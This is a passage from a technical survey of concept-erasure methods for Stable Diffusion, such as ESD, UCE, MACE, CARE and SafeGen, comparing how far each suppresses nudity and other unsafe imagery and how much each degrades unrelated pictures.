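Erasing a phrase with ESD-x also partly suppresses other names for the same thing. In another test, the researchers erased a different paraphrase of "Eiffel Tower", such as "Parisian Iron Lady", from each of five models, then prompted each model with the tower's usual name. The original model drew the tower in 79 of 100 pictures, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average, about half as many.

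Nudity needs a broader edit because it often appears in images without being named in the prompt. ESD-u fine-tunes the layers outside cross-attention, which probably learn to react to signs of nudity in the partly denoised image, and those signs can appear whatever the prompt was. The results for I2P's sexual prompts fit this explanation. With $\eta = 3$ for both methods, detectors classified 23 percent of images as inappropriate after ESD-x and 12 percent after ESD-u, compared with 35 percent for the original model.

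But the layers may not be the whole reason. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) reports that a different training objective, SDD, reduced nudity significantly more than ESD-x while training only cross-attention. It suggests that ESD's negative guidance is the cause, noting that negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, which also use negative guidance, have trouble reducing nudity below a certain level. The public ESD script also supports this, though weakly. An inactive line replaces the target with the prediction without a prompt ($\eta = 0$), and the comment beside it reads "works the best try 5000 epochs". Together, the SDD result and this comment suggest that ESD-u's advantage holds for ESD's own target but may not hold for others.

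### The nudity test against version 2.0

Gandikota and colleagues used each model to generate one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts, then counted the images in which NudeNet found exposed body parts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 such images, version 2.0 produced 417, and version 1.4 after ESD-u produced 134. Compared with the original version 1.4, the count was 48 percent lower for version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, and 83 percent lower for ESD-u at $\eta = 1$, the weakest strength the team tested.

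The drop from 796 to 134 is good evidence about ESD, since the two models differ only in the edit. The drop from 796 to 417 is much weaker evidence about filtering, because version 2.0 also has a different text encoder and the count doesn't separate the two effects. Users wrote the I2P prompts for version 1, before version 2.0 existed. If a prompt led to nudity through the name of an artist whom the new encoder barely recognises, it could fail to do so on version 2.0 even without filtering, which would make filtering look more effective than it was. The new encoder could equally have made some explicit prompts work better, which would make filtering look less effective.

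The ranking of ESD above version 2.0 still seems fairly secure. NudeNet often reports male genitalia where there are none, so the researchers checked that category by hand and found that ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion had removed it completely, while version 2.0 had removed 60 percent. Combining NudeNet with Q16 gives the same ranking. On sexual prompts, ESD-u lowered the share of inappropriate pictures from 35 to 16 percent, whereas Schramowski and colleagues had found a share of 29 percent for version 2.0.

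The comparison with Safe Latent Diffusion depends on the detector. Gandikota and colleagues report that ESD-u at its strongest setting, $\eta = 10$, did better than the strongest preset of Safe Latent Diffusion in every category of exposed body part. With the combined detectors, Safe Latent Diffusion did better, at 6 percent compared with 8 percent for ESD. The two methods seem about equally good at suppressing nudity at full strength.

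The team also erased every term on the list that Safe Latent Diffusion uses, from "hate" to "cruelty". The table compares the shares of pictures that the combined detectors flagged as inappropriate in three categories of I2P prompts.

| I2P category | Version 1.4 | ESD-u, "nudity" | ESD-u, full list | Strongest Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 16% | 17% | 6% |
| Violence | 43% | 37% | 24% | 14% |
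| Shocking | 52% | 41% | 16% | 13% |

Both ESD models in the table use $\eta = 1$. Adding the other terms hardly weakened the erasure of sexual content and greatly reduced shocking pictures, which the filter for version 2.0 didn't attempt to do. Because ESD works from words, a developer who wants to suppress violence needs no violence classifier or labelled pictures.

### Damage to other pictures

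On 30,000 COCO captions, ESD-u with $\eta = 1$ had a better FID than the original model, 13.68 against 14.50. The researchers suggest that this may be because COCO contains no nudity, so a model that avoids it produces images closer to the real photographs. The CLIP score fell slightly, from 0.1592 to 0.1585.

Later measurements don't confirm the improvement. Kim and colleagues used 10,000 COCO captions and found that ESD made FID worse, from 17.56 to 18.65, and lowered the CLIP score from 26.48 to 25.32 (they multiply the score by 100 and evidently compute it differently). Both changes in FID are larger than the variation Dufour and colleagues found between random seeds, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in the set-up. At its weakest setting, ESD seems to have a small effect on everyday pictures, but it is uncertain whether it makes them better or worse.

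Stronger erasure does more obvious harm. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at three strengths, made 1,000 pictures for each of ten kinds of object, and checked whether an image classifier still recognised the objects.

| ESD-u strength | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta = 1$ | 83% | 7% | 13.68 |
| $\eta = 3$ | 88% | 14% | 17.27 |
| $\eta = 10$ | 92% | 34% | – |

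Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 3 removes another five percent of the original 796 pictures, or about 40, and doubles the harm to objects unrelated to nudity. Raising it to 10 removes about another 30 and more than doubles the harm again. A developer might readily accept the weakest setting, but removing the last few nude pictures does a great deal of harm to other content.

Gandikota and colleagues also used ESD-u to erase objects. They trained ten models, each with one class removed, and made 500 pictures of every class with each model. They then classified the pictures with a ResNet-50 network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Average accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2 percent with the original model to 12.6 percent. On the other nine classes it fell from 78.2 to 63.2 percent, a relative drop of almost a fifth.

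The averages combine very different results for individual classes. Erasing "French horn" cut the classifier's accuracy on French horns from 99.6 to 0.4 percent, but also cut its accuracy on the other classes from 75.8 to 49.4 percent. After "church" was erased, the classifier still recognised 54.2 percent of the churches, down from 73.8 percent, because the model had mostly learned to leave off the crosses. Parachutes similarly lost their ribs but often remained parachutes. The training target removes whatever the word adds to the prediction, which may be a few typical details rather than the whole object.

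With unsafe content, too, a model could in principle learn to leave out the most typical details of a violent scene while the scene remains recognisably violent. For nudity, a detector that looks for body parts should catch most such failures. Violence and cruelty have no comparable set of parts to detect, so it is harder to tell whether ESD has removed the subject or only its usual signs.

### What an edit costs

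Gandikota and colleagues train ESD for 1,000 steps with one picture per step. The first two training stages of Stable Diffusion 2.0 used about 2.9 million times as many pictures (2.9 billion, counting repeats), if the stated batch size held throughout.

This ratio overstates ESD's advantage, because each of its steps takes much more work than a step of ordinary training on one picture. Ordinary training adds noise to an existing picture and makes one prediction. ESD first has to generate a half-finished picture, stopping at a random point among 50 denoising steps. That takes about 25 denoising steps on average, and each needs two predictions because of the guidance. The frozen copy then makes two more predictions and the copy in training makes one, for a total of about 53. A full ESD run therefore takes about 53,000 predictions, and the first two stages of version 2.0 took about 54,000 times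 as many. The true ratio of computing work is somewhat different, because ordinary training also works backwards through the network after every prediction, while ESD does so only once per training step. Version 2.0 also saw 1.1 billion of its pictures at the smaller size, which takes less computation.

Kim and colleagues generated about a thousand complete pictures in 32 minutes on one Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. ESD's thousand half-finished pictures should take about half as long, and the weight updates add some minutes, so a run probably takes around half an hour. By comparison, Stability AI's model card lists 200,000 hours on faster chips for training version 2.0.

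The cost comparison is fair for a developer who discovers a problem in a finished model, which is the case Gandikota and colleagues had in mind. It is less fair for a developer who is about to train a new model anyway, because the training run costs about the same with or without a filter and the only extra expense is scoring the images. ESD also starts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which someone had already paid to train.

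An edit that takes little fine-tuning to make may also take little to undo. In their paper, Gandikota and colleagues claim that ESD removes a concept permanently and that users can't circumvent it even if they have the weights. Their project page also describes the erasure as permanent, but says more cautiously that it is not easy to circumvent. None of the experiments described here tested either claim by training the edited model further.

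### Choosing steps and weights more narrowly

ESD-u fine-tunes almost every weight in the same way, at every stage of denoising and for every concept. Several later methods try to reduce the damage by acting only where the concept forms.

Early denoising steps determine a picture's layout, and later steps determine its content and details. *Set You Straight* (2025) therefore reverses the guidance only in the middle and late steps, so that a prompt for the erased concept still produces a coherent scene. It also uses a saliency map, which scores how much each weight contributes to the concept, to choose which weights to train.

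Miao, Fang and colleagues argue in *SDErasure* that the best denoising steps to fine-tune differ from one concept to another. They blame fine-tuning all steps uniformly for strange-looking pictures when a prompt names the erased concept, and for worse pictures of unrelated things. In their experiments, each concept depended on a small set of critical steps. They find those steps by using the denoiser as a classifier. The idea is that a caption that fits a picture helps the denoiser predict the noise, so the concept presumably forms at the steps where its name helps most.

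Training then shifts the model's predictions at the chosen steps, either towards a substitute concept or away from the unwanted one. Two further loss terms preserve the early steps and the concepts that should remain, a protection that ESD's loss lacks. Miao and colleagues report that their method lowered FID from 9.51 to 6.74 while still removing the target. These scores aren't comparable with ESD's 13.68, since FID depends on the pictures used, but the drop suggests that much of the damage from earlier methods was avoidable.

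Kim and colleagues instead fine-tune a smaller set of weights, and they also change the training target. They object that ESD pushes "nudity" towards the prediction for an empty prompt, which contains no information about what should replace it. A nude person on a beach may turn into a different scene, and the model also gets worse at generating related concepts such as "person". Their method, PAIR, shows the model a specific replacement.

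To build the examples, they generated 1,100 nude pictures with version 1.4 and discarded 27 in which a detector found no nudity. An image-editing model then put clothes on the people and left the rest of the scene alone. The researchers kept the 1,000 pairs in which the two pictures matched best. In training, the prediction for the clothed picture and its caption takes the place of the prediction without a prompt:

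$$\epsilon_\theta(\text{nude}) \leftarrow \epsilon_0(\text{clothed}) - \eta\left[\epsilon_0(\text{nude}) - \epsilon_0(\text{clothed})\right]$$

All the predictions start from a noisy version of the nude picture, so PAIR skips the sampling loop that takes up most of an ESD step. However, it has to make the pairs beforehand. Making the pairs took 83 minutes and the erasure took 24, about 1.8 hours in total for one concept.

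To limit how much of the model changes, Kim and colleagues build on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix fixed and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, an addition of rank 4, the size used here, has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. A variant called DoRA treats each column of the weight matrix as a vector and trains its length and direction separately. The researchers found that large changes of direction went together with distorted scenes, so they wanted to change direction only where that would affect nudity.

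FiDoRA uses Fisher information to find the weights involved in nudity. Fisher information measures how much a small change in a weight affects the loss. The method computes it for the nude pictures and the clothed ones, then divides the first result by the second. A high ratio marks weights that matter for nudity but little for anything else in the scene. Before training, FiDoRA moves the part of the original matrix that best captures these weights into the trainable addition and freezes the rest. It trains 0.05 percent of the parameters.

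Kim and colleagues tested the target and the choice of weights separately. The table gives the share of pictures that still showed nudity on a selection of I2P prompts, followed by FID. The original model showed nudity in 51 percent of pictures and had an FID of 17.56.

| What they trained | ESD's target | Paired target |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8.00%, FID 18.65 | 6.67%, FID 18.63 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 12.00%, FID 20.89 | 4.33%, FID 19.06 |
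| FiDoRA | 6.33%, FID 18.63 | 2.67%, FID 16.93 |

Training fewer weights did not help by itself. With ESD's target, ordinary LoRA left more nudity than full fine-tuning and worsened FID more. Training only weights chosen by Fisher information removed slightly more nudity than full fine-tuning but left FID unchanged. Only combining the chosen weights with paired pictures clearly improved both. The damage from ESD therefore seems to come from both its target and the number of weights it changes.

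PAIR's advantage is smaller on other measures. Its CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, was 25.10 on ordinary captions, slightly below ESD's 25.32. The score for preserving the original picture's layout rose only from 74.6 to 75.1. The difference was larger when fifty volunteers compared the results of four methods on 50 pictures. Asked which method removed nudity and kept the rest of the scene, they chose PAIR 49.2 percent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance.

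## Unified Concept Editing and SafeGen: editing how the model reads text or how it forms images

ESD trains either the cross-attention layers or nearly everything else in the denoiser. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and SafeGen each change a much smaller part of one of these two groups. UCE changes only the cross-attention matrices that take in the prompt's vectors, and it computes their new values with a formula instead of training. SafeGen trains only the self-attention layers, which don't take the prompt as input, to turn explicit images into mosaics whatever the user typed.

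*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the weights in each part of Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser, which has about 859 million in total. The matrices that UCE rewrites hold 19.2 million weights, or 2.2 percent. The self-attention layers hold 49.6 million, but about a quarter of those are in output matrices that SafeGen leaves fixed, so it changes roughly 37 million weights, or 4.3 percent.

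### A formula for the new weights

Every cross-attention layer has one matrix, $W_k$, that turns a word's vector into a key, and another, $W_v$, that turns it into a value. The prompt enters the denoiser only through these matrices, so a developer can try to suppress a concept by changing the keys and values they produce for it. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in its method, UCE.

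The developer writes two lists. List $E$ contains the concepts to erase, each with a vector $c_i$ and a target output $v_i^*$. List $P$ contains concepts to preserve, with vectors $c_j$. UCE looks for the matrix $W$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert_2^2$$

The first part is small when every erased concept produces its target output, and the second when every preserved concept produces the same output as before. To erase an artist, the researchers use the old output for "art" as the target, and to erase nudity, they use the old output for an empty prompt.

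This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, so it has an exact solution. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} (W c_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^T + \sum_{c_j \in P} (W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j)\,c_j^T = 0$$

Solving for $W$ gives the new matrix as a product, $W = G H^{-1}$. The first factor combines the outputs that the developer wants with the vectors that should produce them:

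$$G = W^{\text{old}} \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^T + \sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^* c_i^T$$

The second factor depends only on the listed vectors:

$$H = \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^T + \sum_{c_i \in E} c_i c_i^T$$

A program computes this separately for the keys and the values. The edit takes less than a minute and needs no pictures.

The inverse in the formula exists only if the listed vectors span the whole space. Stable Diffusion 1.4's prompt vectors have 768 entries, so a list of fewer than 768 vectors can't do that. TIME, an earlier method that UCE generalises, avoids the problem by adding a penalty, $\lambda \lVert W - W^{\text{old}} \rVert_F^2$, on any change to the matrix. *Empty SPACE* (2026) likewise describes UCE's objective with a third term, which guarantees that the inverse exists and helps preserve other concepts.

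### How an edit damages concepts on neither list

A small example shows where the damage comes from. Suppose word vectors have only two entries and the old matrix is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. Let $(1, 0)$ stand for "nudity", with $(0, 0)$ as its target, and let $(0.6, 0.8)$ stand for "swimmer", which the developer wants to preserve. "Sea", with the vector $(0, 1)$, is on neither list.

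The target for "nudity" is zero, so only "swimmer" contributes to $G$. Both concepts contribute to $H$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix sends "nudity" to $(0, 0)$ and leaves "swimmer" at $(0.6, 0.8)$, so it satisfies both requirements exactly. But it sends "sea" to $(0.75, 1)$, which has a large component in the direction of "nudity", where "sea" had none before the edit. This new vector is exactly 1.25 times the one for "swimmer", so the denoiser would treat "sea" as an exaggerated "swimmer".

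This happens because the matrix must give the first entry of every input zero weight to erase "nudity". The first entry of the output for "swimmer" must still be 0.6, which can only come from multiplying its second entry, 0.8, by 0.75. The same matrix applies to every other concept, so the first entry of each output is also 0.75 times the concept's second entry.

The damage to "sea" comes from protecting "swimmer". If the developer used TIME's penalty with a very small $\lambda$ and no list of preserved concepts, "sea" would stay at $(0, 1)$ and "swimmer" would move to about $(0, 0.8)$.

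Adding "sea" to the preserved list doesn't solve the problem either. The matrix can meet only two of the three conflicting requirements exactly, so the formula returns a compromise that sends "nudity" to $(0.18, 0)$, "swimmer" to $(0.3, 0.8)$ and "sea" to $(0.24, 1)$. Some nudity survives, and the other two concepts change. With 768 entries, the matrix can meet many more requirements at once, but a long enough list of similar concepts could cause the same conflict.

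### What UCE removed and preserved

Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on nudity by repeating the I2P test from the ESD paper. UCE reduced nudity by 49 percent and ESD-u by 64 percent. A smaller reduction would be expected from UCE because it edits only cross-attention. They compare UCE's result to that of ESD-x, which also changes only cross-attention.

The earlier ESD paper reported an 83 percent reduction for ESD-u on the same prompts, so these percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. UCE's 49 percent therefore isn't directly comparable with the 48 percent the ESD paper reported for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

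UCE changed ordinary pictures less than ESD did. The UCE paper measured this with LPIPS, which compares two pictures using neural network features and gives a lower score the more alike they look. It also measured FID against the original model's pictures, which shows how far the edit shifted the model's output.

| Model | FID against real photographs | FID against the original model | CLIP score | LPIPS |
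|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.4 | 14.49 | – | 31.32 | – |
| ESD-u | 14.16 | 3.73 | 30.45 | 0.23 |
| ESD-x | 14.45 | 2.33 | 30.81 | 0.18 |
| UCE | 14.84 | 1.82 | 31.26 | 0.12 |

UCE erased objects better than ESD-u in the same ten-class test. Average accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2 to 2.6 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for ESD-u. After erasure, the classifier still recognised 8.4 percent of churches with UCE and 54.2 percent with ESD-u. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 79.8 percent with UCE, slightly above the original model's 78.2 and far above ESD-u's 63.2, even though the researchers hadn't listed those classes for preservation.

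This result may understate the damage. The worked example suggests that damage would be worse among concepts with similar vectors, and this test has few of those, since its ten classes include things as different as a fish, a parachute and a French horn.

In a test that came closer to the limit, the team took the names of 1,000 artists, erased some and listed the rest for preservation.

| Artists erased | FID | CLIP score |
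|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| 1 | 14.37 | 31.35 |
| 50 | 15.10 | 31.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 |

Erasing up to 100 artists did little harm on ordinary captions, but erasing 500 ruined the model. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to generate images at all. Another possible explanation comes from the formula, which makes each erased name produce the output for "art". Once the erased names cover most of the 768 directions, almost any word will produce something close to that output, which would also explain why the CLIP score fell so far on captions that mention no artist.

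Gandikota and colleagues prefer editing partly because filtering the training data can have unpredictable effects, such as introducing new biases. The same formula can also reduce biases, for example by setting the target for "doctor" to a mixture of genders or ethnic groups. When they combined debiasing with erasing styles and nudity, the reduction in nudity rose from 49 to 58 percent. They don't explain the gain. One possibility is that many I2P prompts name artists, so erasing styles also weakened some prompts that led to nudes.

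### MACE: erasing a hundred concepts

UCE changes the response to a concept's name, but other words in the prompt also carry information about the concept, because the text encoder mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's vector. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the marker that ends the prompt, the model still generated a puppy. Their method, MACE (Mass Concept Erasure), first targets the information about the concept in the other words, then the name itself.

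MACE's first step is a closed-form edit like UCE's. To erase "airplane", it adjusts the key and value matrices so that the surrounding words in a prompt containing "airplane" produce the same outputs as they would if the prompt said "sky" instead. This step does not yet change the response to "airplane" itself. A second term, calculated in advance from COCO captions, preserves the response to ordinary text.

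In the second step, MACE trains a separate LoRA module for each concept. The original model generates eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation network marks the region $M$ where the object appears. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{l} \lVert A^{i}_{t,l} \odot M \rVert_F^2$$

where $S$ contains the words of the concept's name and $A^{i}_{t,l}$ shows how strongly each patch of the picture attends to word $i$ in layer $l$ at step $t$. The symbol $\odot$ means that the program keeps the attention inside the marked region and ignores the rest. As the loss falls, the airplane-shaped region stops responding to the word "airplane".

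Training concentrates on steps with fairly little noise. At noisier steps, a portrait is still a vague face that could become anyone, so changing those steps to remove Bill Clinton could also affect other people called Bill or Clinton. Lu and colleagues found that concentrating on the less noisy steps helped most with large sets of overlapping names and only slightly in other cases.

The last step combines the modules. A weighted average would dilute them, because with 100 modules of equal weight each would have only a hundredth of its original effect. MACE instead solves another least-squares problem:

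$$\min_{W^*} \sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{j} \lVert W^* e_j - (W' + \Delta W_i)\,e_j \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{j} \lVert W^* e_j^{p} - W e_j^{p} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix, $W'$ is the matrix after the first step, $\Delta W_i$ is the module for concept $i$, and $q$ is the number of concepts. The vectors $e_j$ come from text about the erased concepts, and the vectors $e_j^p$ come from text to preserve. The final matrix $W^*$ should produce the same output for each erased concept as that concept's own module would, and the same output for everything else as the original model did.

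Lu and colleagues erased up to 100 concepts this way and reported better results than earlier methods on objects, celebrities, artistic styles and explicit content. Kim and Qi mention a later method, EMCID, that combines closed-form updates with a training stage and handles more than 1,000 changes at once.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes MACE as computationally intensive because it trains a module for every concept, and notes that the method doesn't work on autoregressive image models, which generate a picture piece by piece without denoising. Its computing time is modest by the standards of this field, though. In timings for ten concepts collected in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026), MACE took about nine minutes on one graphics card, while SPM, which also trains a small module per concept, took about 20 hours.

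The side effects look more serious. Upman and colleagues also report results from the developers of AdaVD, a competing method, who measured how much each erasure changed pictures of other concepts. After MACE erased Snoopy, the FID was 118 for Mickey Mouse, 66 for "legislator" and 43 for "dog", compared with 33, 18 and 20 for SPM. MACE suppressed Snoopy more strongly, but it also changed pictures of other concepts much more, even unrelated ones such as "legislator".

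### Protecting concepts that nobody listed

A developer can't list every concept worth preserving, so several methods try to make the edit more selective. LocoEdit, which *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* uses for comparison, applies a closed-form edit only to the cross-attention layers and heads most responsible for the concept. A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. *Empty SPACE* repeats a UCE-style update several times and produces a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

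AdaVD leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes during image generation. When a word's value vector $v$ resembles the erased concept's value vector $t$, AdaVD subtracts the component of $v$ along $t$. Snoopy's $t$ also contains features common to cartoon characters, so erasing Snoopy also degrades images of Mickey Mouse. CARE, by Upman and colleagues, builds on AdaVD and uses a few examples to estimate which features the erased concept shares with others.

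CARE therefore records the values of a few concepts to keep, six by default, as the rows of a matrix $B$. It replaces $t$ with a corrected direction:

$$d = \left(\frac{1}{M}B^T B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

$M$ is the number of kept concepts. The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the kept concepts share and leaves more of what is peculiar to Snoopy. CARE then removes the part of the value that lies along $d$:

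$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{\langle d, v\rangle}{\langle d, d\rangle}\,d$$

The factor $\delta$ is close to zero when $v$ is not very similar to $t$. A large $\gamma$ makes the correction negligible, which reduces the method to AdaVD, while a small $\gamma$ gives more protection.

The vectors from the earlier example can also stand for values here. With $\delta = 1$, subtracting along the original direction would reduce "swimmer" from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 0.8)$. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and "swimmer" as the only kept concept, CARE leaves "swimmer" at about $(0.49, 0.86)$. But "nudity" then ends up at about $(0.25, 0.43)$ instead of zero, so protecting "swimmer" leaves "nudity" only partly removed.

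In the experiments, CARE often removed the target concept more fully than AdaVD and changed other pictures less. Erasing Bruce Lee with CARE lowered the CLIP score for his name to 18.4, compared with 20.7 for AdaVD and 30.8 for the original model. Pictures of Tom Cruise also stayed closer to the original model's, with an FID of 5.9 compared with 13.1 for AdaVD. CARE was less successful when Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together. It still changed pictures of other characters less than AdaVD did, but it removed Mickey Mouse less completely, with a CLIP score of 22.6 compared with 19.9.

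When Upman and colleagues removed Bruce Lee, keeping closely related concepts gave the worst results in their comparison, for both removal and preservation, because protecting those concepts also protected him. This could be a particular problem with nudity, where the concepts most in need of protection, such as swimmers and classical sculpture, are also the closest. The team tested only characters, styles and celebrities. Because CARE changes no weights, anyone who downloads the model can run it without CARE.

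UCE and MACE change only the weights that the denoiser uses to read text. Xiang and colleagues tested both methods after using them to erase nudity. On ordinary prompts, recognisable explicit nudity fell from 35.6 percent of pictures to zero with both. An attack that bypasses the prompt still produced nudity in 41.5 percent of cases with UCE and 43.2 percent with MACE, compared with 42.4 percent for the unedited model. Both edits had evidently cut the link between words and nude pictures but left the model able to make such pictures.

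### SafeGen: disrupting the picture itself

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that ability with *SafeGen*. They argue that nobody can list every phrase that leads to an explicit picture, since an adult film actor's name or a description of an innocent-looking scene may be enough. Nude pictures, however, look alike. SafeGen therefore trains the denoiser to respond to what is forming in the picture.

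It does this through self-attention, which can help locate a body wherever it appears in the image. Li and colleagues report that training only the self-attention layers worked better than training every layer that doesn't read text.

The training data consist of 100 triplets, each containing a nude picture, a censored copy of it and an ordinary photograph of people. An automatic tool makes the censored copy by covering the nudity with a mosaic of blocks 20 pixels wide in a picture 500 pixels across. The ordinary photograph comes from a separate collection and shows a different scene.

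During training the prompt is always blank. The program adds the same noise $\epsilon$ to the nude picture's latent $z^n$ and to the censored one, $z^m$. Li and colleagues write the loss as a sum over all denoising steps and treat noise as a simple addition to the latent. For a single step, it amounts to

$$L_m = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t^n, t) - (\epsilon + z^n - z^m) \rVert_2^2$$

An ordinary denoiser predicts the noise $\epsilon$, and subtracting it restores the nude picture. SafeGen's training target also includes the difference between the nude picture and the censored one. Subtracting both leaves the censored picture, so the denoiser learns to replace nudity with a mosaic as it removes noise.

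The ordinary photograph, with latent $z^b$ and its own noise $\epsilon^b$, keeps the usual training target:

$$L_p = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t^b, t) - \epsilon^b \rVert_2^2$$

The total loss is $0.1\,L_m + 0.9\,L_p$, so most of the weight goes to preserving harmless pictures. Training takes 1,000 steps and changes only the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values in self-attention.

Blank prompts are enough because one network makes both of the predictions used in classifier-free guidance. Li and colleagues emphasise the edit's effect on the prediction without a prompt, but the prediction with a prompt passes through the same self-attention layers, so the edit can affect it too.

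### The 99.4 percent result and Stable Diffusion 2.1

Li and colleagues tested SafeGen on four sets of prompts. One contains the 931 sexual prompts from I2P. Two come from SneakyPrompt, an automatic attack that disguises sexual requests with either ordinary words or invented ones. They made the last, NSFW-56k, by having a captioning model describe 56,000 pornographic pictures. The table gives the percentage reduction in exposed body parts relative to Stable Diffusion 1.4.

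| Method | SneakyPrompt, ordinary words | SneakyPrompt, invented words | I2P, sexual | NSFW-56k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 64.9 | 54.1 | 47.5 | 66.4 |
| Safety checker | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.7 | 72.9 |
| ESD | 84.2 | 85.3 | 63.9 | 74.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 81.8 | 80.3 | 82.6 | 73.6 |
| SafeGen | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.7 | 99.4 |

SafeGen's best-known result is the 99.4 percent reduction in the last column, from 4,533 detected body parts to 27. These counts may come from a sample smaller than the full set of 56,000 prompts. With one picture per prompt, the original model would have exposed only about one body part for every twelve pictures, which seems far too few for captions of pornography.

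The result varied little with the choice of training pictures. With five different random sets of 100 triplets, between 27 and 32 body parts remained. The figure for SneakyPrompt is less certain. The table gives 98.2 percent for SafeGen alone, but in another experiment, on 200 of the prompts with ordinary words, SafeGen alone removed 92.8 percent of the nudity and reached 98.2 percent only when combined with the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. The two experiments used different samples, so the matching figures may be a coincidence.

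SafeGen removed far more nudity than Stable Diffusion 2.1 on every set of prompts. Li and colleagues use 2.1 as the example of retraining on filtered data, despite its looser filter. The comparison shows that SafeGen beats a widely used model, but it is much weaker evidence of what strict filtering could achieve.

On 25,000 ordinary COCO captions, Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a better FID (18.27) than SafeGen (20.31) or the original model (20.05). Version 2.1 differs from the original in more than its data filter, so its gain is harder to interpret than SafeGen's small loss. SafeGen lowered the original model's CLIP score from 24.56 to 24.33, while ESD lowered it to 23.97.

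Li and colleagues also asked 82 adults to each judge 30 pictures per method, all made from prompts intended to produce explicit content. About 2 of the 2,460 judgements of SafeGen's pictures, or 0.08 percent, were "sexually explicit". Methods that cover people with clothes did worse here than their counts of body parts would suggest, because a clothed scene can still be sexual.

Participants also compared SafeGen with a tool that puts a mosaic over nudity in the finished picture. They judged 46 percent of the tool's pictures explicit, compared with 0.07 percent for SafeGen. This suggests that SafeGen disrupts much more of the picture than just the exposed areas. SafeGen is therefore less helpful than a method that adds clothes when users get an explicit picture by accident.

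When the prompts were harmless, participants found that SafeGen had wrongly censored fewer than 1.4 percent of 1,500 pictures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SafeGen may also censor nude sculptures. They reduced the problem by adding pictures of sculptures and of men in beach shorts to the harmless training examples. These examples again specify what to preserve, but with pictures instead of words.

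### A later evaluation with lower figures

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, tested SafeGen again and found much lower removal rates. Across six sets of prompts, it removed between 58.6 and 92.3 percent of nudity. Two of the sets come from sources that Li and colleagues had also used:

| Prompts | Method | Li and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual | SafeGen | 92.7% | 58.6% |
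| I2P, sexual | ESD | 63.9% | 81.0% |
| I2P, sexual | Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 82.6% | 67.6% |
| SneakyPrompt | SafeGen | 98.0–98.2% | 85.6% |
| SneakyPrompt | ESD | 84.2–85.3% | 83.6% |
| SneakyPrompt | Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 80.3–81.8% | 45.5% |

A harsher test could explain why most figures fell, but not why ESD's figure rose on I2P and overtook SafeGen's. Qi and colleagues were promoting their own method, SafeGuider, which detects unsafe prompts and alters them before they reach the denoiser. That gave them a reason to make all rival methods look weak, but no obvious reason to favour ESD over SafeGen.

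The detector may explain the gap. Xiang and colleagues observed that NudeNet often flags censored pictures as nude, and SafeGen outputs censored pictures. A different version of NudeNet, or a lower threshold, could therefore flag many of SafeGen's mosaics but not ESD's clothed figures. Li and colleagues also used NudeNet, so this would explain the gap only if the two teams' settings differed. Until someone repeats the test with human judges, it seems safest to treat 99.4 percent as a result for one set of prompts, not as SafeGen's general removal rate.

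The two teams agree much more closely about SafeGen's side effects than about its removal rate. On COCO captions, Qi and colleagues measured a CLIP score of 28.33 for SafeGen and 28.41 for the original model, with identical LPIPS scores. SafeGen therefore seems to do little harm to everyday pictures.

### Training both kinds of layer on pictures

VisualErase, the method of Xiang and colleagues, also learns from pairs of pictures, but the replacement is a realistic picture instead of a mosaic. For nudity, the team used an image-editing model to add clothes to 109 pictures and left everything outside the edited area unchanged. PAIR uses similar examples but gets its training targets from a frozen copy of the model. VisualErase calculates them directly from the two pictures. In the notation used for ordinary training, the target is

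$$\epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}}\,\left(z^{\text{nude}} - z^{\text{clothed}}\right)$$

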